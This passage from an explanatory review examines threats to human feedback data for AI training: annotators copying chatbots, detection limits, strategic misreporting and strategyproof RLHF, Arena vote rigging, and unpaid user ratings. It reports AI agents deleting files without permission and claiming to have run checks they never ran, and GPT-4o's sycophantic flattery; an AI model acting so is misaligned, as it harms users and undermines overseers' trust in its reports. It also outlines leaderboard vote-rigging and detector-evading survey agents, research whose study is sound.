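The low rate is surprising given how little the workers risked. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the assisted submissions and 99.7% of the others. If using AI raised the chance of getting caught by only that 0.1 percentage point, the $1,000 in the example would become $20,000. Fear of losing money can't be what stops most people. Some are presumably honest, and on a two-minute questionnaire, using a chatbot may take more effort than it saves. Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users took longer than the others, about ten minutes compared with six, though that difference could be due to chance.

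AI agents that complete a whole survey by themselves are a separate worry. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the political scientist Sean Westwood built one in 2025 whose answers were indistinguishable from a person's. Few people seem to use them so far. Sehgal and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gordon and colleagues in which agents made up no more than 1% of respondents on most platforms, though Gordon works for Prolific, which has an obvious interest in that result.

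The only evidence from commercial annotation is anecdotal. Cox (2026) interviewed three contractors on OpenAI projects for *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*. Two said that people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands. A Mercor spokesperson told Cox that the company removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task.

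The 1% figure may be too low for annotation work. Sehgal and colleagues found more AI use on submissions that paid better and took longer, and annotation projects often pay well and last for weeks. But a contractor on $50 an hour also has more to lose than someone filling in a survey for a pound.

### What it does to the data

Like other consistent shortcuts, copying an AI can do more damage than random clicking. Suppose 60% of tenants prefer a short answer, A, to a long one, B, and some annotators consult a chatbot that always picks B. If 20% of the judgments come from the chatbot, A wins only 48% of the comparisons and the reward model learns to prefer B. If the same 20% were random, A would still win 58%. At the 1% rate that Sehgal and colleagues found, A would win 59% and the developer would hardly notice. But in a specialised project with ten annotators, two who rely heavily on the chatbot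 are enough to reach 20%.

The developer therefore receives one model's bias labelled as a human preference. Mistakes get through in the same way. If the annotator judging the tenant's question asks a model that has learned the same foreign rule that appears in answer B, the model will probably rate B highly. By submitting that rating, the annotator endorses an error that only they could have corrected.

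Opinions also become more uniform. When Xu and Malkin asked how drone operators should handle people's data, 29.6% of ordinary participants wanted it deleted, compared with 11.1% of suspected AI users. Some of that gap may come from differences between the people in each group, but a developer who trained on the suspected AI users' answers would underestimate how much the public cares about deletion.

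The same problem affects labels that developers use to test a model. For *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) hired 410 annotators to label excerpts from community conversations, many of them about COVID vaccines. Some worked alone, while others saw AI-suggested labels that they could reject. The labels chosen by a majority of annotators overlapped with GPT-4's by 40% when they worked without suggestions and by 81% to 87% when they saw GPT-4's suggestions.

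Schroeder and colleagues then graded GPT-4 against both sets of human labels. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the assisted ones, though the model hadn't improved. One theme, people basing their vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in 200 excerpts in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones. Nobody knows which set was more accurate, since the themes were a matter of interpretation. But a developer who saw only the second score would think the model was much closer to unaided human judgment than it was.

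### Why agreement no longer shows that a person did the judging

Agreement and consistency used to be evidence of care because careless people mostly gave unrelated answers. But two annotators who consult the same chatbot will tend to agree, and someone who consults it twice will usually get the same verdict. Golden questions don't help much either, because companies choose pairs with an obvious winner, and a good model will pick it too.

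To test how badly this affects preference judgments, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, took 10,461 comparisons of AI answers and replaced some of the annotators with simulated cheats. Up to a fifth copied GPT-4, and others answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. When the researchers scored annotators by plain agreement, a genuine annotator scored higher than a cheat 65% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

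Their own method got it right 85% of the time. The company first asks a chatbot all the questions and groups the questions by its answers. Within each group, it scores annotators much as the multi-task rule does, subtracting agreement that comes from habit. Annotators who copied that chatbot give the same answer throughout a group, so all their agreement counts as habit and they earn almost no points. An annotator earns points by noticing something the chatbot missed that another annotator also noticed.

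The method works best if the company picks the same chatbot as the cheats, and it may fail against people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's. An honest annotator who agreed with the chatbot about everything would also earn nothing. Even in the simulation, some genuine annotators scored below the average cheat.

### Bans and detection

Asking people not to use AI helps somewhat. In a second experiment with 720 people, Veselovsky and colleagues combined polite or direct requests with obstacles such as showing the text as an image. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with neither measure and 15.9% with a direct request and an image. Xu and Malkin found no suspected AI users among 50 Prolific participants they had asked not to use it, but they found only four in the comparison group.

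Making it harder for annotators to use AI has side effects. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of workers still used AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policies. Blocking pasting also removes the best clue that someone has used AI.

A ban on using AI does little if nobody enforces it. Among submissions where researchers had decided whether to pay, Sehgal and colleagues found 60 in which people had used ChatGPT despite clear instructions not to, and the researchers had paid for all of them.

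Enforcement depends on detection, which is poor. In *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026) added AI-generated answers to three surveys from before 2020 and tested detectors on them. The best detectors did well on text written entirely by a chatbot, but little better than chance on AI agents that imitated a particular respondent throughout a survey. When set to wrongly flag 5% of real people, the best existing detectors caught 12% of these agents. Wang and colleagues' own detector, which looks for habits such as answering every optional question at a similar length, caught 27.7%.

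For 1,000 respondents, that better detector would produce roughly these results:

| Share who are AI agents | Agents caught | People wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 50 |
| 10% | 28 | 45 |
| 30% | 83 | 35 |

If 1% of annotators were AI agents, a company that dropped everyone the detector flagged would lose about 18 honest people for each agent it caught. The detector also needs several written answers from each person, so it can't assess a simple choice between A and B. More than half of the AI-assisted submissions in Sehgal and colleagues' study involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers.

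According to Cox, an internal document forbids contractors who review others' work on OpenAI projects from using AI detection tools, because the tools "are not reliable". Reviewers look instead for repetitive wording, overused dashes and very fast work. The document also bars them from explaining their suspicions, so that cheats can't learn what to hide. That is sensible, but it means an honest annotator who writes quickly and likes dashes can't defend herself, because she isn't told why she is suspected.

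Judging a person's whole record is probably better than judging single answers, because a few people do most of the cheating. Removing the 21 heaviest users would have cut the rate in Sehgal and colleagues' study from 1% to 0.4%. These users are hard to identify, though. A detector that misclassifies someone's natural style as a chatbot's will repeat the error on their other answers, so ten flags against one annotator aren't ten independent pieces of evidence.

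### Watching people work

To keep annotators from using AI, a company could have them work in an office, or on a locked computer with a recorded screen. There is little direct evidence about how well this works. In a pilot with 88 students in a supervised room, Xu and Malkin didn't see the browsing of other websites that was common among their online participants. However, they had told each student whether to use AI.

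Hiring one supervisor for every ten annotators, at the same wage, adds 10% to the wage bill. Recording screens is intrusive, and fixed office hours would remove the flexibility that draws many annotators to the work. A company could supervise everyone more cheaply for an occasional hour and check whether their answers resemble a chatbot's much less than usual. Nerves could explain some of the change, so the company would have to treat it as a reason to investigate further, not as proof that an annotator had been using AI.

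### Letting the AI help openly

There is a good case for allowing some assistance. In Veselovsky and colleagues' second paper, summaries the classifier attributed to AI kept 40% of the original's essential keywords, compared with 31% for those it attributed to people. People who wrote their own summaries after being directly asked not to use AI kept fewer keywords than those who weren't asked. A blanket ban can also hurt honest people who need help with language. The rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects ban even Grammarly and AI translation.

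Santy and colleagues argue against both blanket bans and full automation. They would let people use AI as a tool as long as they stay engaged with the task, and they blame careless use on dull, fragmented work. One of the dismissed contractors fits this explanation, having told Cox of feeling "no joy in the work". This is only one person's account, though, and that person had reason to blame the work after losing the job for cheating.

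AI could help an annotator find the law that applies to the tenant's question, as long as she checks what it finds and still decides which answer is better. It would be much less useful for judging tone, because it would then be supplying the opinion the company wanted from her.

An experiment by Schroeder and colleagues shows how hard it is to keep annotators making their own judgments. They adopted most of the AI's suggestions even when told that an AI had produced them. The suggestions made them more confident but no faster. They did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so they seem to have followed the AI even though they were paying attention.

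A company could reduce this effect by recording the annotator's own choice before showing her any AI output, then letting her revise it and keeping both versions. It could also let the AI supply evidence but no verdict. Neither idea has been tested much for preference judgments. Keeping some unassisted judgments for comparison would also be wise. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025), which examined AI labelling in research, found that as few as 100 human labels protected against false findings better than elaborate corrections based on AI labels alone.

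Asking annotators to disclose AI use only works if they tell the truth. Xu and Malkin promised that admitting to AI use wouldn't affect anyone's pay, but every Prolific participant denied it, including those whose pasting looked suspicious. Hourly pay would make honesty easier, since an annotator paid a fixed price per task gives the company a reason to cut that price if she admits that an answer took her six minutes.

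## What happens when contributors want to steer the model?

The annotators considered so far want to be paid and don't care how their judgments affect the model, but some contributors care a great deal. A campaigner for tenants' rights might read two answers about eviction closely, know which one is better, and pick the other because she expects that choice to push the model her way. Paying her to put in more effort won't make her honest, because she is already careful. She'll also pass a self-consistency check, because she knows what she's trying to achieve.

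### Who has a motive

Political groups are obvious candidates for trying to steer a model. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes Washington Post tests involving the Ballot Brief, a website that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots say about US elections. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers to election questions, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. The motive is clearly real, but publishing web pages, as he did, is an easier way to act on it than getting a job as an annotator.

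Companies have a financial stake in public rankings. Arena, the public voting site, raised money in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026). Arena also sells model developers analysis based on visitors' feedback, so false votes could mislead developers as well as people choosing between models.

Workers who correct a model that could take over their jobs may also have a reason to let its mistakes through or to keep what they know to themselves.

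### Why averages invite exaggeration

Suppose five people tell a developer how cautious its chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 1. Their ideal settings are 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the developer uses the average, 0.4. If the last person reports 1.0 instead of 0.6, the average moves to 0.48, which is closer to what she wants.

The others can do the same. Once everyone exaggerates as much as it helps them to, the reports are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. The person in the middle has to report 0 to keep the average at 0.4. The setting ends up where it started, but the developer now thinks the five people, whose views are moderate, are split into two hostile groups.

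The median, the middle report, doesn't have this problem. It stays at 0.4 when the last person reports 1.0. She can move it only by reporting below 0.4, which would take it further from her ideal. The same is true of everyone else, so the rule is *strategyproof*, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) traces this result to Moulin's work on voting. The result requires each person to have one ideal setting and to like other settings less the further they are from it.

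The median doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle. If the top two people wanted 0.9 and 1.0, the median would still be 0.4, while the average would rise to 0.56. The median also offers little protection against extra accounts. If the last person reports 0.6 under two more names, the median of the seven reports rises to 0.5.

### Lying about one answer to help another

A preference judgment leaves less room for exaggeration, because the annotator can only pick A or B. If those were the only answers the model could give, an annotator who preferred B could do no better than say so, but lying becomes useful when the model could also give a third answer.

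Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that ordinary reward models behave much like the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. If a model is trained on unlimited comparisons and can give each answer any score, it ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the average share of people who prefer an answer to a randomly drawn alternative. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), this can give annotators who understand the rule an incentive to misreport their preferences.

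For example, suppose three of five tenants prefer answer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five rank C last.

| What the tenants report | A's score | B's score | C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 80% | 70% | 0% |
| B's two supporters claim that C is better than A | 60% | 70% | 20% |

B's supporters have put B first without lying about whether they prefer it to A, which is the comparison they care about. Their lie is that they prefer C to A, and a golden question could catch it because every honest tenant prefers A to C. If C were a decent answer, though, the lie would look like an unusual preference.

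Halpern and colleagues add that many developers take a majority vote on each pair before training, which amounts to a different rule that ranks answers by how many others they beat. In the example, A still beats both B and C by three votes to two, so the lie fails. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* recommends rules that always choose the answer that beats every other one, if there is one, because such rules are harder to manipulate. But a majority vote needs several people to judge each pair, and it hides how divided they were.

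### The price of making lies useless

Developers can train a model in a way that gives no annotator a reason to lie, but only with a large sacrifice or under strong assumptions. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* for a setting in which k annotators each compare n pairs of answers chosen in advance.

In one model, how much an annotator likes an answer is a weighted sum of its features, such as length, formality and caution. Everyone considers the same features but gives them different weights. An honest annotator chooses between answers according to her true weights, with the randomness of the Bradley–Terry formula. A strategic one invents a different set of weights and chooses as though they were hers. She cares only about how much she will like the finished AI model's answers, while the developer wants to maximize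 the average annotator's satisfaction.

Kleine Buening and colleagues examined two existing methods designed for annotators who disagree. Neither was strategyproof, meaning that an annotator could benefit from misreporting her preferences. With one of the methods, a single annotator could, in the worst case, turn a nearly ideal model into an almost worthless one by pretending to care about a feature that matters to nobody.

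In a simplified example, nine tenants each get one point of satisfaction from a plain answer and none from a legalistic one. A tenth has the opposite taste, so plain answers win by nine points to one. Only the legalistic answers have numbered paragraphs, which nobody cares about. If the tenth tenant acts as though numbering were worth ten points to her, legalistic answers win by 11 to 9. She can do this by picking the numbered answer almost every time, because such consistency counts as a very strong preference in the formula.

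This attack works because the method estimates each person's preferences separately and then adds them up. A developer who pools everyone's choices in one reward model is less vulnerable to it. If each of the ten tenants supplies a tenth of the judgments, no tenant can move the share favouring plain answers by more than ten percentage points, however strongly she pretends to feel.

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k annotators, any strategyproof method will, in the worst case, achieve at most 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, or a tenth with ten annotators. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that a strategyproof method must either always follow one particular annotator or always choose between two options fixed in advance. The first is terrible when everyone else disagrees with that annotator, and the second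 when nobody likes either option. Collecting more data doesn't improve this worst case. But if annotators mostly agree, following one of them reduces average satisfaction only slightly, so the typical loss could be much smaller.

To avoid that price, the researchers add assumptions and use a version of the median:

1. The algorithm estimates each annotator's weights from her choices, together with a range of other weights that are also plausible.
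2. For each feature, it takes the median of the annotators' weights. Since the weights are uncertain, this gives a range of possible medians.
3. It scores every model it could train using the medians in that range that are least favourable to that model.
4. It chooses the model with the highest score.

This makes lying nearly useless. The most an annotator can gain from it is proportional to κ√(d/n), ignoring a small logarithmic term. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons each annotator makes, and κ (kappa) is lower when her comparisons cover the possible kinds of answer better. If each annotator makes four times as many comparisons, the limit on her gain falls by half.

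The finished model's shortfall from the ideal has two parts, one proportional to √(d/k) and the other to k√(d/n), where k is the number of annotators and n is the number of comparisons each one makes. Adding annotators reduces the first part but increases the second. Going from 25 annotators to 100 halves the first part, but each annotator must make 16 times as many comparisons to keep the second from growing.

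The most important assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature independently. In the tenants' example, it could add numbered paragraphs to plain answers, so that pretending to love numbering would no longer favor legalistic answers. Real features are harder to separate. More cautious answers, for example, are usually longer. The developer must also know which features matter, and satisfaction must be a weighted sum of them. Each annotator's comparisons must cover every kind of answer a liar might steer the model towards, including bad ones. Finally, the guarantee relies on the median getting close to the average as more annotators join, which is reasonable if tastes are spread evenly around the middle but not if they are lopsided.

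### Learning whom to trust

Another approach is to give annotators more influence if they have been accurate in the past. In the system that Hao and Duan (2024) propose in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, each annotator states the probability that response A is better than response B, and the developer takes a weighted average. After releasing the updated model, it learns which response customers preferred and adjusts each annotator's weight:

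new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

The number α (alpha) controls how quickly a contributor loses influence when she makes mistakes. If she believes that A has a 70% chance of being preferred, she does best to say 70%, because her squared error will then average 0.21 by her own estimate, compared with 0.30 if she says 100%.

Cruder rules can reward exaggeration. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, an annotator gets full weight if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight if it is within 0.5, and no weight otherwise. If she believes A has a 60% chance, her expected weight is 0.3 if she reports 60% and 0.6 if she reports 80% or more.

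Hao and Duan assume that annotators want as much influence as possible over the long run, whereas Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that they want a particular kind of model. A campaigner could answer honestly about recipes and spreadsheets for months, then use the influence she had earned to lie about rent control. Hao and Duan's proof doesn't cover her, because she is willing to lose that influence afterwards.

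It also explains why Hao and Duan's 2024 paper rejects the median. If annotators want their own report to be the one the developer uses, they all have a reason to report the same number, whatever they believe. Neither the median nor a plain average identifies who is most accurate.

The bigger obstacle is that the developer has to find out the right answer later. The 2026 paper applies the method to road traffic and radio channels, where sensor readings or transmission records eventually reveal it. According to the paper, generic crowd work, such as tasks on Mechanical Turk, can't be verified this way. For matters of taste, a developer could treat the majority opinion among customers as the right answer, but that would penalise people who honestly disagree with the majority, as peer prediction can.

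Learning may also be slow. Hao and Duan prove that, after T rounds with N annotators, the system's average squared error will exceed the best annotator's by at most 3√(ln N / 2T). With five annotators and weekly updates, that limit is 0.37 after a year, which is more than the total error of 0.25 anyone could get by always saying 50%. This is a worst case, and the system did much better in a simulation, where the most accurate of five annotators had over 90% of the weight after 500 rounds, but that many weekly updates would take nearly ten years.

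### Do people lie when it helps them?

In *HirePeer*, Kotturi, Kahng and colleagues gave 170 Mechanical Turk workers a financial incentive to rank their own work too highly. Each worker corrected the typos in a review of a mobile phone, then ranked it against other reviews. The researchers said they would combine everyone's rankings and pay a $5 bonus to anyone whose review came first, with smaller bonuses down to fifth place. On average, workers ranked their own review at 4.2, while votes on Amazon placed it sixth out of eight.

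Another group read that their ranking wouldn't affect their own review's final position, because the researchers were using an impartial method. They placed their own review at about 5.5. Kotturi and colleagues describe this as a fall in exaggeration from 30% to 10%. Telling workers that the method was meant to stop them cheating made hardly any difference.

The gap between the two groups is good evidence that workers were acting strategically, because the explanation removed the benefit of lying. The remaining half a place could reflect workers' pride in their own work or doubt about the researchers' promise. Even the workers who could gain by lying were fairly restrained, since they could have put themselves first without penalty.

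A second experiment showed that preventing strategic behaviour can do more harm than the behaviour itself. Workers wrote advice for newcomers to Mechanical Turk, then compared pairs of other people's advice. The top ten out of 50 would earn bonuses of up to $10, so workers could benefit by marking down their rivals. The resulting ranking still scored 96.6% for agreement with workers who had nothing at stake. A separate group used an impartial method, designed to remove that incentive, and scored 88.8%. Two other impartial methods did worse.

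That impartial method ignores about three-quarters of the comparisons, which probably accounts for some of the loss. Workers were also more likely to think their effort had no effect on where their own advice ranked, and Kotturi and colleagues suspect this made them less careful. If so, taking away workers' influence over their own rank removed a reason to be careful as well as a reason to lie.

*Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) found in an online experiment that people also adapt their behaviour to get better recommendations. For example, a user might skip a video she would enjoy to avoid being shown more like it. In all of these experiments, the person who misled the system stood to benefit directly, whereas an annotator gains much less from slightly changing a model that millions of other people use.

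### Votes on public rankings

False votes could change Arena's ranking quite easily if nothing stopped them. In simulations from *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), 322 votes moved a model from fifth place to fourth, and 3,127 moved it to first. But the attacker would have had to ask about 206,000 questions to reach first place, because each model appears in only a small share of contests.

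In *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, Min, Pang and colleagues (2025) added simulated votes to a record of about 1.7 million real ones. A few hundred were enough to improve a model's rank. In one demonstration, a small model gained 15 places, compared with one place under normal voting. So few votes can matter because neighboring models in the ranking often have very similar scores.

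Both teams assumed an attacker could usually tell which models had written the answers, which Arena tries to hide until after the vote. They told Arena about the problem in 2024 and did not alter the real ranking. Arena already limited bots and rapid voting, and it was adding logins and other checks. In January 2025 it said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. That is reassuring about crude attacks, but Arena might not have noticed well-hidden ones, and the commercial stakes have grown a lot since then. Careless votes are a separate and probably more common problem.

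### How much of this happens in commercial data?

There seems to be no published case of annotators lying about their preferences to steer a commercial model, and no estimate of how often it happens. Kleine Buening and colleagues say only that annotators might do it. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain. They also cite Mechanical Turk workers, but those workers lie about their background or devices to qualify for better-paid tasks, not to change a model.

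Deliberate steering is probably rare among ordinary contractors. An annotator sees a small share of the comparisons, doesn't choose which ones, and may not know how the developer will combine them. If she tried to steer the model, she would be risking her job for a very small change in it. The danger is greater when a handful of experts supply all the judgments on a sensitive subject, or when anyone can open an account and give feedback.

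Steering would also be hard to detect. An annotator who always prefers the answer that favours landlords may be lying, or she may think landlords are usually right. If a campaign group floods a feedback form with opinions its members really hold, nobody has lied, but the feedback becomes less representative.

A developer could look for steering with a variation on Kotturi and colleagues' experiment. The developer would randomly set aside half the comparisons on a contested subject for research only, and tell annotators truthfully which ones would train the model. Sincere opinions should be about the same in both halves. A difference could mean that people were steering, but they may also read more carefully when their choices count, so the developer would need to run the same test on a subject nobody feels strongly about.

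## What can be learned from users who give feedback unpaid?

Few people who use a chatbot want to influence how it behaves. A tenant might use one to find out whether she'll get her deposit back. If she taps the thumbs-up button before writing to her landlord, the developer learns that she liked the answer when she read it, but not whether the landlord returned the deposit.

Users have a big advantage over annotators because they ask questions they need answered and know what they want. But they have little reason to judge an answer carefully, or to judge it at all.

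Some feedback from unpaid users is deliberate, such as a thumbs-up or a choice between two replies. The rest comes from ordinary use, when a user edits a draft, asks for another attempt, complains in her next message or lets an AI agent run a command. Any of these signals can mislead. For example, people edit good drafts to sound more like themselves, and they ask for second attempts out of curiosity.

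A high average rating can also hide failures. In *MonitrLLM* (Ojewale, Encarnación and colleagues, 2026), 26 students reported on their ChatGPT conversations for two weeks, scoring their satisfaction out of five and noting how each conversation went. Satisfaction averaged 4.19, yet 23.1% of the tasks failed by the students' own accounts. The students weren't necessarily pleased with bad answers, since the overall average would still be about 4.2 if the successes averaged 4.6 and the failures 2.8. They also chose which conversations to report, so 23.1% isn't ChatGPT's general failure rate.

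### Who bothers to rate

Even on a website built for voting, visitors usually don't vote. *Celebrating Community Impact*, published by Arena (then called LMArena), reports just over three million votes from "tens of millions" of model pairings. If that means at least 20 million, visitors voted on roughly 15% of pairings at most. Arena gives voters a small reward by revealing the models' names. Ordinary chatbots offer no such reward for clicking a thumbs-up button, so their feedback rate is probably lower.

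A low response rate would matter less if the people who rated were typical of all users. Suppose 10,000 tenants use the chatbot and 9,000 are satisfied. If 1% of the satisfied tenants and 5% of the others press a button, the developer gets 90 thumbs up and 50 thumbs down. That is an approval rate of 64%, although 90% of the tenants are satisfied.

Now suppose the developer makes the chatbot compliment people on their questions. The compliments don't satisfy any more tenants, but 2% of the satisfied tenants now press the button. Approval rises to 78%, so the developer sees a 14-point improvement even though the chatbot is no more useful. The error would be the same with ten times as many tenants.

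### Approving an agent's actions

An AI agent may ask permission before it deletes a file or sends an email. A user who clicks to approve is judging the agent's behaviour, but she clicks mainly to let the work continue, because refusing would stop the task she asked for.

Checking properly is also tedious when the agent is usually right. Suppose one in 200 requested actions is harmful and each request takes 20 seconds to read. The user would spend over an hour reading for every harmful action she caught. Many people would start clicking "approve" out of habit well before that.

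A developer can't tell from the approval rate whether users have stopped checking actions before approving them, because a careful user would approve 99.5% of these actions and a careless one 100%. The developer could measure the habit with something like a golden question, by having the agent occasionally propose an action that the user should refuse, in a setting where approving it does no damage. Frequent tests would annoy people, though, and with rare ones it would take a long time to learn much about any one user.

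Arena ranks agents partly on unpaid feedback from users. It gives users approve and disapprove buttons on every turn and treats the last click on a task as the task's outcome. It also compares praise with complaints and checks whether the agent acts on corrections.

The correction score shows how easily such signals can reward the wrong behavior. At first it measured only whether an agent fixed a mistake after the user pointed it out, so an agent had to make mistakes to score at all, and making more gave it more chances. In September 2026, Arena began scoring every turn it could judge, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, so that agents also get credit for needing fewer corrections.

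Users cannot see some of the faults in work they approve. Arena (2026) compared 27 models across 90,000 agent sessions and found models deleting files without permission and claiming to have done checks they never ran. A user might notice a missing file, but she could easily approve the work of an agent that falsely said it had run the tests.

### How thumbs-up ratings contributed to flattery

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model *sycophantic*, or overly agreeable. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

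OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the sycophancy of a model update partly to user ratings. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and for this update it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

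This can happen without anyone wanting flattery. Suppose a candid answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 6 and 9.

| Weight on user ratings | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.7 | 6.3 |
| 40% | 6.8 | 7.2 |

Training favours the candid answer until ratings make up a third of the total, then switches to the flattering one.

OpenAI's pre-release tests didn't stop the update. A small group of users tried it, and their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage suggested that they liked it. This test was unlikely to catch the problem because it relied on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage and went with the users' reactions.

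OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday night it was changing the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and said it would block a launch over behaviour or personality problems, even if the user tests looked good. It promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional trial phase in which users could comment before a release. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and said it would weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

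These were sensible changes, but long-term satisfaction is hard to measure too. Someone may keep returning to a chatbot for years because it agrees with her.

The episode is also weaker evidence against thumbs ratings than people sometimes assume, because OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and didn't report what happened when it removed only the ratings. They probably contributed, but nobody outside the company can say how much. OpenAI still considers them useful, since a thumbs down usually means that something went wrong. It is reasonable to treat a thumbs down differently from a thumbs up, because it at least shows the developer where to look for a problem, whereas users may give a thumbs up for either help or flattery.

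### Complaints in ordinary conversation

Users complain in words much more often than they press feedback buttons, and their words can explain what was wrong. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) looked for such feedback in two public collections of chats, LMSYS and WildChat. The LMSYS chats come from Arena, where people are often testing the models, while the WildChat ones come from people who used GPT models for everyday tasks.

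Researchers labelled 109 conversations by hand. In the WildChat conversations, 30 of the 34 second messages from users contained feedback, as did 85 of the 86 user messages from the fifth onward. Praise was rare, and the rest of the feedback consisted of rephrased requests, corrections, complaints and requests for missing information. These all counted as negative feedback, which is a broad definition because someone who asks for more detail may have been happy with the first answer. The count also leaves out everyone who gave up after one reply.

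Finding feedback automatically is harder. When Liu and colleagues gave whole conversations to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, it found only 36% of the messages they had marked as feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged weren't feedback.

Praise was a poor indicator that the model had behaved well. In both LMSYS and WildChat, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average, because some users praised the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to *jailbreak* the model (talk it out of its safety rules) and used praise as encouragement. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would therefore reward some that the model should not have given. The WildChat results were more mixed, because the requests that led to praise there were also the best written.

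Liu and colleagues then tested whether the feedback could improve two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, each with about seven billion parameters. One method simply promoted answers that users had praised and suppressed those they had criticised. The others trained the models on new answers by GPT-4o-mini, which was better than the models in the original chats. It answered random requests, or requests that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the complaint. GPT-4 graded the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, and on part of WildBench, a collection of longer and harder requests from real users. These are the scores for training on WildChat:

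| Training method | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| Promote praised answers, suppress criticised ones | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| New answers that took the complaint into account | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

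Using the content of users' complaints produced the best scores on short questions. On the harder questions in WildBench, it did much worse than ignoring the feedback and copying a better model's answers to random requests. Most of the improvement on WildBench therefore came from the better model, and none of it came from the complaints.

Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unspoken wishes may follow the instructions less closely. If the tenant replies, "Shorter, please, and I have a cat," GPT-4o-mini writes a short answer that covers pet damage, and training teaches the model to give that answer to her original question. Her complaint is honest and useful, but it applies only to her, so the next tenant, who has no cat and wants the details, gets a worse answer.

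Both models in the experiment were small and are now old. The grader was also a model, so nobody knows whether the people who complained would have preferred the new answers. The experiment is still good evidence against training on every chat log.

Signals that ignore what people write can be worse. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained a chatbot on cues such as whether people replied and how long they kept going. Several cues improved its responses overall, one by 12 points over the original chatbot. But rewarding replies produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provoking people makes them answer. A cue that combined length with signs of joy cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%.

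A long conversation may not be a good sign, since people keep typing when they haven't got what they need. In Ojewale and colleagues' study, conversations with several turns failed 2.5 times as often as single exchanges.

When users don't comment on an answer, it is just as hard to tell whether they were satisfied. *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024) describes a model that learns by judging whether the user's next message is positive or negative, and that is instructed to treat moving on to the next stage as positive. That makes sense for a task with clear steps, where people usually move on because the last step worked. But in open conversation, a user who gives up on a bad answer and changes the subject would also be counted as satisfied.

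### Careless votes on a public ranking

Arena's visitors get free use of the models whether or not they read the answers before voting. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) tested how much careless voting could distort the ranking. It replaced some of 55,000 real votes on 64 models with random ones and tracked the rankings of three models.

When 10% of votes were random, one model rose from 39th to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed 21st. When hostile voters cast that 10% and always backed the model they wanted to promote, all three rose by at least four places. Zhao and colleagues also got 100 automated votes past Arena's bot detection, using only ties to avoid affecting the results.

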